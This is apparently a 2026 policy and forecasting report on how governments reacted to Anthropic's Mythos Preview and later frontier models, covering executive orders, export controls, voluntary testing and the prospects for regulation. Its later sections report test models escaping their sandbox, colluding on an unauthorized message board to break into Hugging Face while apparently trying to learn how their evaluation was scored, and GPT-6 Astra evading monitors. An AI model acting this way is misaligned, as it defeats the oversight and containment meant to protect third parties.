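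A few weeks later, the administration was already trying to limit who could use Mythos Preview, though it had not yet issued any order. Platformer reported that the White House cited security in opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve government customers as well, but the company denied any shortage. The security concern had some basis, since unauthorized users had reached the model through an outside vendor, according to TheWrap.

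Other officials wanted more access for themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and helps protect classified networks, was using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Microsoft products. The White House was looking for a way around the government's own restrictions on Anthropic so that more agencies could use the model.

### From an "FDA for AI" to a voluntary scheme

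In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the risks of advanced models. On May 4 the New York Times reported that Trump might set up a working group of executives and officials, and that one proposal was a government review of new models (as summarized in Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026)). According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, some officials wanted the government to see new models first without having the power to block them.

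The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had a small testing program and agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On May 5 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) reports that the center had completed 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. But it had only about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024. A think tank aligned with Trump wanted Congress to give the center $50 million to $100 million a year.

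The next day, Hassett told Fox Business that future models with similar risks should be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The comparison implied a much stronger policy, in which the government could block a model's release as the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market. Hassett also thought it quite likely that testing would eventually cover all AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

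His colleagues did not adopt his position. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, who had met Anthropic's chief executive in April, reportedly played down the remark inside the administration. Two days after the interview, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the draft order would not require government approval. The administration had therefore dropped the mandatory version almost two weeks before the lobbying that stopped the first signing.

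Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted control, and the draft gave the NSA the central role. Görgen objects that the FDA comparison fails here too. The FDA publishes its evaluations and people can challenge its decisions in court, but an intelligence agency normally keeps its work secret.

Mitchell (2026) reported on May 20, in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, that the draft order also postponed any decision about what to do if the government's tests found a model dangerous.

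### The canceled signing

The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House canceled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

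Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. One of its sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models. Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto czar in late March, as Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) notes, but he still had access to the president and influence with him.

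Sacks reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become mandatory. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reports this account and Politico's more mundane explanation that the best-known chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies.

The industry was divided over the order. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that OpenAI supported it and that the order's opponents found allies at the National Economic Council and on Vance's staff, although Hassett and Vance had been among the officials most visibly alarmed in April. Trump's political supporters were also divided. Shortly before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

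Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that a 90-day review would have had drawbacks. A company that took part would have released its models later than one that didn't, and CAISI might not have been able to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. But they think the risk of cyberattacks outweighed these drawbacks. They argue that without a settled procedure, the government would still get access to models through private arrangements, and would write rules in a hurry after a serious attack.

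Trump signed the order twelve days later, in private. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found only two notable differences from the May draft. The signed order cut the government's maximum early access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the consultations, where the draft had named only the head of a standards agency within the department.

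Some reports made the retreat from the draft order sound larger than it was. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's 90-day review as mandatory, but the draft that Gizmodo published was voluntary too, and its clause against mandatory licensing matches the signed order's word for word. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that Sacks praised the final order for expressly forbidding a licensing scheme. Because the draft had the same clause, it can't explain why he preferred the final order, though the shorter access period might. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but had otherwise lost.

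### What the order provides

The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mostly concerns the government's own defenses. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would share the work of finding and repairing software flaws. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, in some cases including the most capable AI models, which could help some of the defenders outside Glasswing. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

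For new models, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified test of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, among others.

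The same agencies had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the early access to protect critical infrastructure.

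The access period comes before the release to partners, which can be well before a public release. Anthropic's staff first had a version of Mythos Preview on February 24. If the government had received it the same day and used all 30 days, partners could have started on March 26, twelve days before the April 7 announcement. With a 90-day period, they would have waited until May 25, almost seven weeks after the announcement. In fact, many partners had been using the model for several weeks by April 7. A long review would therefore have delayed the people repairing software, so there is a security argument for the shorter period as well as a commercial one.

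The threshold could cover a model of any size, but it applies only to cyber ability. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was no better at hacking than its predecessors. Secrecy makes it hard to forecast which models the order will cover. A developer has to ask the government whether a model passes the NSA's test, and outsiders may never learn the answer.

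Choosing partners jointly gives officials some influence over which companies get a powerful tool first. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that the government could use that influence to favor some companies over others, and that companies left out might be less prepared for new attacks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* denies any such intention.

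Under its final clause, this part of the order cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can refuse to take part, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. However, the clause limits only what officials can do under this part. The order leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, and later in June the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic's models.

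This part of the order therefore has about the same legal force as a standing offer of a testing agreement, but it may still change what companies do. The law firm Skadden's guide, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

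### Reactions in other countries

Foreign governments reacted just as quickly, and most of them referred to Mythos Preview by name:

| Government | Date in 2026 | Act | Reference to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | April 10 | Finance ministry and central bank meet bank executives | A topic of the meeting |
| Britain, ministers | April 15 | Open letter to business leaders | Cites official tests of the model |
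| Britain, communications regulator | The following week | Letter to operators of essential services | Names it and cites the same tests |
| Britain, financial authorities | May 15 | Joint statement on cyber resilience | Does not name it |
| Germany | June 8 | Decision to found an AI safety and security institute | Minister gives it as an example of a model to test |

Financial officials were among the first to react. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that finance ministers and central bankers mostly discussed Mythos at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, which they had expected the war in the Middle East to dominate. In Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026), Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, urged regulators to work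 out quickly what the model meant for them. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, at the request of Bailey, who chairs it.

Britain had its own evidence from the AI Security Institute's tests. In their letter *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told companies that AI was beginning to do work that had required rare expertise. Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses* confirms that they relied on the institute's tests. Ofcom, the communications regulator, was more measured, describing Mythos Preview as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws than any model the institute had previously assessed, and as part of a rapidly accelerating trend.

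A month later the FCA, which supervises British financial firms, joined the Bank of England and the Treasury in calling current frontier models a "step-change in capability". The three bodies told firms to repair flaws faster and prepare to recover from attacks, but said they were not introducing new expectations. Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate*, report that the Bank and the FCA had no plans to regulate AI in the sector because the technology was moving so fast.

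Germany's National Security Council approved a new AI safety institute six days after Trump signed his order. Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger said it should quickly test models such as Claude Mythos, to which the German government had at first had no access, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) traces the idea to a commitment that Germany made in Seoul in May 2024. Researchers had proposed a design in October 2025. Mythos Preview probably made it more urgent for Germany to fulfill this overdue commitment. The institute, which Germany formally launched in Berlin on August 31, evaluates models and advises the government but has no power to regulate developers.

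### How far Mythos Preview caused the order

The timing suggests a strong connection between the announcement and the order. The administration had spent more than a year removing rules on AI developers, but it began to discuss pre-release reviews within a month of the announcement and signed the order 56 days after it. Officials also named the model while working on the policy. Hassett called Mythos "the first of them" and said building a system to handle such models was "pretty much what we're working almost full time on right now".

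The order's text is further evidence of Mythos's influence. It focuses on finding and exploiting software flaws, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold the model. Its plan to give trusted partners early access closely resembles Project Glasswing. The decision to have the Treasury run the clearinghouse puzzled one of Axios's industry sources, but Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that it reflects Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos.

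Some of the policy predated Mythos. The White House fact sheet does not mention Mythos and presents the order as a continuation of earlier work, including a national cyber strategy from March 2026. The omission is only weak evidence that the order was unrelated to Mythos, because the administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and had little reason to give it credit. Better evidence comes from a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), who said that one testing framework was in preparation before Mythos. But under that framework the Pentagon would have tested models for use by federal, state and local governments rather than examining commercial models before release. This evidence is consistent with Bloomberg's summary that Mythos led officials to speed up existing efforts to shape AI policy.

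Concern about AI-assisted attacks had also been growing for other reasons. IAPS cites a 2025 operation in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work. It also reports that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The administration might eventually have acted on this evidence without Mythos Preview, but before April its public position was still that AI developers needed fewer rules.

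OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the most plausible substitute for Mythos Preview. Axios wrote in early May that it matched Mythos Preview's capabilities, although Epoch AI later estimated that it was weaker at hacking. GPT-5.5 can't explain the early April meetings, which were about Anthropic's model. But because of GPT-5.5, officials would probably have faced a similar problem soon anyway, and a rule for all developers made more sense than a private arrangement with Anthropic. Without Mythos Preview, a similar order would probably have come later, perhaps by months.

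Lobbying and disputes within the Trump administration explain the delay in signing the order better than Mythos Preview's abilities do. Trump rejected 90 days of access on May 21 and accepted 30 on June 2, and no new test result explains the change. His reasons for signing are less clear than his reasons for canceling. Someone with a perfect forecast of the model's hacking ability in April could have predicted alarm in Washington, but would have had little basis for predicting a voluntary order with a 30-day limit.

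### The role of Anthropic's warnings

Another explanation is that officials were reacting mainly to what Anthropic told them. Sacks had earlier accused people who warned about AI of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning they wanted to scare governments into adopting rules that would favor established companies. Anthropic did strongly influence the first reactions. It announced the danger, supplied most of the evidence, briefed senior officials and attracted attention by refusing to sell its product. According to Görgen, its spending on federal lobbying had also risen from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later.

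The charge is most convincing for the first few days. When Bessent and Powell met the bankers on April 7, almost all the public evidence came from Anthropic. IAPS urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk, but it also complained that most evaluations of the model relied on the developer's own reports. It wanted the US government to build up its own ability to test models.

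Governments quickly got independent evidence about the model. By April 15, British ministers could cite tests by their own institute. The NSA was soon using the model, so the US government did not have to rely on Anthropic's description. The administration also had little inclination to trust Anthropic, which it had blacklisted two months earlier, and it opposed the company's plan to give the model to more customers.

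By May, the disagreement within the administration was mostly about how to respond. Even Sacks did not dispute that the hacking ability was real. He said that month that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, and concluded that America should strengthen its computer systems and leave its AI companies alone. IAPS similarly expected Chinese developers to match Mythos Preview by November 2026.

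Anthropic's warnings probably sped up the reaction, and the way it released the model gave officials a template for the order. Anthropic announced the model's ability and its danger together, so it is hard to say how much officials would have done in response to the test scores alone. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, which came without demonstrated attacks, had much less effect.

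## What happened to the models that followed Mythos

The June 2 executive order promised developers a voluntary review, but agencies had until August to design it. In the meantime, officials handled new leading models case by case. They used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took both off the market for nearly three weeks, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Both companies' models had roughly the hacking ability that Mythos Preview had shown in April. More capable models arrived in the autumn, and no public restriction on them is known.

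### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Officials expected the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent a total of thousands of hours over several weeks helping the company try to defeat Fable's safeguards.

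At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and Quartz (2026) reports that it had only about 90 minutes' notice. So it switched both models off for everyone. The directive did not affect Anthropic's other models.

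The government cited national security, but Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken it to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

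Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results, and that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a commercial product. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such methods, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic did support giving officials the power to block unsafe models, under a law with a clear and transparent process. Two days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing of models for cyber, biological and other dangers.

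The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks potentially harmful ones. Anthropic reported that it stopped the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The underlying model was no less capable, so officials seem to have been more worried about its safeguards than its ability. It is hard to judge from outside how serious the weakness was. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, tried both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but this is the company's summary of their view.

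On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to any future model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick records the company's agreement to collaborate on future releases.

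Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have started to write a common scale for the severity of such weaknesses. In their draft, a weakness scores higher if it lets users do much more than existing tools allow, works for many kinds of attack, needs little skill to use and is easy to discover. Anthropic proposed the scale because governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Until they have one, a forecaster who learns of a weakness can't tell whether officials will ignore it or withdraw the model.

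The directive also cut off allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling", in part because the administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. Just Security points to another inconsistency. In a June 5 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A week later the government made Anthropic cut off allies that were already using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems.

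### OpenAI's limited preview

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began the limited preview the next day with about 20 partners, whom the government had approved individually, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them more mildly, as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

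A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like", and added, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." Quartz reports that OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 as capable as Mythos 5.

The published results are slightly less impressive. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions, was competitive with the older Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself. OpenAI rated all three versions "High" for cybersecurity on its risk scale, below "Critical". The blogger thezvi concluded in *GPT-5.6* that Sol was much better than GPT-5.5 but still short of Mythos. Officials had therefore intervened over a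 model that was approaching a level another company had already reached.

During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had accepted the delay but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

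### The unpublished framework

Both companies asked for a repeatable procedure, and for a while it seemed they would soon have a public one. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) described negotiations over standards for releasing advanced models. The Center for AI Safety cited a Financial Times report that the White House might publish its approach within days, with leading roles for CAISI and the NSA.

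The White House completed the framework by its August 1 deadline but kept it secret. On August 3, an official confirmed that it was final and that industry partners would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework tests hacking ability, as the June order required.

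There is a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to stay just below the threshold. It is harder to justify keeping the procedure secret, including how long a review takes and what a company can do if it disagrees with the result. Secrecy also favors companies that have already read the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked in September for the framework to be published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

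The framework was still unpublished on October 13. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who can read it, and whether developers who take part may still share models with other governments. The last question is more pressing because of a September request that US agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. British ministers had the institute's results on Mythos Preview eight days after Anthropic announced the model. If US agencies use their full 30 days first, Britain could receive a model too late to have results ready at launch, unless developers finish their models earlier or the two governments share their findings.

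### The autumn releases

GPT-6 Astra was the first prominent model known to have gone through government review after the White House completed the framework. On September 3, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-5.6, which the government had held back for 13 days, was one level lower.

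Even so, no public request to delay Astra is known. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the administration had reviewed the model and called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said it was voluntary, "But we of course did it." OpenAI had already slowed the release on its own to add safety tests. It offered Astra first to a limited set of organizations and planned to open it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers had access to the strongest cyber capabilities.

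Officials may have had less reason to intervene because the company had already done much of what they would have asked for. But the risk remained. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to try.

Officials are not publicly known to have ordered or requested a delay to any of the later autumn releases, which include the GPT-6.2 models, Google's Gemini 4 family and Claude Fable 5.2. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but companies also limit access for technical and commercial reasons. The lack of news is weak evidence that officials did not intervene, because under a secret framework a company could give the NSA early access, change a model or postpone a launch without anyone outside finding out.

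### Scale, cyber ability or relations with the government

| Model and release date in 2026 | Scale | Ability | Developer's relations with the administration | Known US response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Same class as Mythos Preview | At least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview | Poor: court fight with the Pentagon | Export controls for 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June | Not disclosed | Close to Mythos Preview at hacking | Cooperative | Limited preview for 13 days |
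| Grok 4.5, July | Reportedly three times its predecessor | Cyber ability unclear | Close: Elon Musk has the president's ear | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's largest training run | OpenAI's first Critical rating for cybersecurity | Cooperative | Voluntary review |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | Not disclosed | First on a general index | Testing agreement since May | None known |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | Update within a class | Large gain in programming | Dispute, but closer work on testing since June | None known |

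Model size is the weakest explanation for these government responses. Grok 4.5 was much larger than its predecessor, but officials are not known to have tried to delay it. Officials did resist GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had not presented it as unusually large. Size may still matter indirectly, because larger models tend to be more capable.

Hacking ability explains the two June interventions much better. A source gave it as the reason for the request to OpenAI. The Commerce directive covered only Anthropic's strongest models, and the company's weaker Opus models stayed on sale. If the administration had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, it could have restricted everything the company sold, or at least Opus 4.8, its next most capable model.

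The models' level of ability seems to have mattered more to the interventions than any sudden gain. Mythos 5 improved on Mythos Preview only about as much as Anthropic's old trend predicted, and GPT-5.6 was catching up. Both models had reached, or were about to reach, many more users than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted from the start. A forecaster who waited for another departure from the trend would have missed both interventions. It would have been more useful to ask when the next model would reach Mythos Preview's level and how widely its developer planned to release it.

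Relations with the government can't explain why officials intervened, since they also restricted OpenAI, a company they were on good terms with. Those relations may explain why Anthropic received a legal order with almost no notice while OpenAI received a request. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's shutdown. However, Anthropic had also given the government early access to Fable 5. A simpler explanation is that officials heard about the problem with Fable 5 when the model was already public, so it was too late to ask for a slower launch.

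Grok 4.5 doesn't help separate these explanations, because Musk is close to Trump and the model may also have been too weak to cause alarm. Musk said in November that even the later Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to the International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Whether the government restricts a highly capable Grok would be much better evidence.

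GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case to explain by ability alone, because it had a higher cyber rating than GPT-5.6 but met less visible resistance. High cyber ability seems to determine whether officials examine a model, but whether they then restrict it appears to depend on its safeguards, the company's release plans and whether they have had time to test it.

### Reactions to the Hugging Face breach

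In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

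The breach required considerable skill, but governments had to respond to an event that had already happened and to the company's failure to prevent it. Officials learn from a test score what a model could do if someone misused it. After a breach there is a victim and a company to hold responsible, so prosecutors and courts can act without deciding how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

California took that route when it sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The suit came about four months after the breach, while the directive came only three days after Fable 5's release. But the suit can lead to a public examination of the evidence, which the directive never did. The suit does not show how California would respond to a more capable model that had caused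 no harm.

The federal response to the breach is harder to identify. The White House finished its testing framework a few weeks later, but the June order had already set the August deadline, so the breach can't explain why the framework exists or when it was due. It could have affected the contents, which are secret. OpenAI still released Astra in early September, although Axios notes that the breach added to public worries about the pace of AI development.

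Fable 5 falls between these categories. Nobody is known to have caused harm with the method in Amazon's report, so the directive was not a response to an incident in the same sense. But officials already knew the model's abilities when they let Anthropic release it, and they acted later because of new information about its safeguards. Forecasters should therefore treat the discovery of a weakness as a separate trigger that can occur at any time after a release and that no capability forecast will predict.

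### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on advanced models. Altman told Axios in September that he had expected a "basic framework" after he testified in 2023. He blamed the speed of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress to do big things.

Bills introduced in 2026 include the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls them early attempts to deal with questions such as when the government may restrict a model and who can overrule it. Neither is known to have become law. The think tank wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided it discloses the decision and companies can challenge the restriction in court. Several senators have written to the administration to ask about the secret framework.

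Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much more restrictive bill in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law either. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

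### Is this licensing?

With no statute in place, critics say the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the supposedly voluntary order had really set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress, which is well to its left, reached the same conclusion. In its view no single step amounts to licensing, but together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it first and when the public gets it. (Conner wrote both that analysis and the later list of open questions, so the two are not independent.)

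Lutnick's words support the critics. When the controls ended, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A week later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for GPT-5.6. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

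The official's statement is largely right as a description of the law. In an ordinary licensing system, a company may not sell its product without permission and faces a penalty if it does. The June order contains no such rule and expressly disclaims one. Another Just Security article argues that the president could not have created a licensing requirement without a supporting statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. Even the directive against Anthropic, which restricted access by foreigners, did not forbid the company to release its models to Americans.

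The critics' argument is about what a sensible company will do, given what happened to Anthropic. Cooperating delayed OpenAI by 13 days, while Anthropic's public model was unavailable for 19. If a day of delay and a day of shutdown do a company equal harm, cooperating is the better choice only when refusing carries more than a 68% risk of a shutdown (13/19). But a shutdown disrupts customers who already rely on the model. If each day of shutdown does three times as much harm as a day of delay, cooperating is better once the risk exceeds 23%. A company also can't know in advance that a shutdown will end after 19 days.

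Companies may have reasons to cooperate other than fear of export controls. OpenAI was already working with officials before the directive, and a company may want expert testers or want to share the blame if something goes wrong. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in early May. That was more than a month before the government was known to have used export controls on a model.

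The critics accurately described what happened in June and early July to models at about the level of Mythos. Two companies reluctantly waited for officials to be satisfied before releasing or restoring a model. It is less clear whether the description still fits. Astra's review may have been a condition of release in practice, or it may have been the kind of consultation the order describes. Only the unpublished framework or the people involved could show which it was.

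The uncertainty also leaves room for abuse. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly favor one company, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. These examples are hypothetical, and the Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Public rules and a right of appeal would help outsiders distinguish legitimate actions from abuses. The clearest test of whether the system is voluntary would be for a developer to refuse a review and release a model of this class anyway, which no major American developer is known to have tried.

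## Forecasting what governments will do after the next jump

In June 2026 the US government forced two leading AI models off the market for nearly three weeks by sending a letter to one company. Most forecasting questions about US regulation in 2026 will probably still resolve "no", because they concern statutes or binding rules for all developers. Forecasters have tried to predict government reactions like this one with prediction markets, theories of policy change, written scenarios and counts of past cases. The markets correctly predicted that Congress would pass little, but they were less useful for predicting executive action, which is how the US government has mostly responded to advanced AI.

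### Forecasts of a US law in 2025

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the implied probability is about 30%. Other platforms ask participants for probabilities and combine the answers.

One of the most precise questions was the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates AI before January 1, 2026?* For the answer to be yes, Congress had to pass a bill and either get the president's signature or override a veto. The bill had to mention AI, target it specifically and create binding requirements, such as safety standards, bans on certain uses or enforceable compliance rules. Executive orders, agency rules under existing laws, research funding and study committees did not count. The final crowd forecast was 1%, and Congress passed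 no such law. The crowd was already at 1% in June 2025, according to another page from the initiative.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. RAND's crowd scored 0.0001. But Congress had never passed a law of this kind, so it was easy to forecast that none would pass. The score is weak evidence that the crowd could recognize a year in which one would.

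A much looser Metaculus question, *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, had the same deadline, and in January 2025 its 25 forecasters put the chance of a "yes" at 65%. They had less information than RAND's crowd did in June, but the wording could explain part of the gap between the two forecasts. Both chambers passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which prohibits publishing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. RAND explained that it concerned content and did not directly regulate AI systems, but someone who read only the words "AI regulation" could reasonably have counted it.

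Two narrower questions also resolved "no". Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* required, for a "yes", laws or orders meant to ban leading companies from publishing models with dangerous capabilities. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* tracks a similar contract on the betting site Polymarket.

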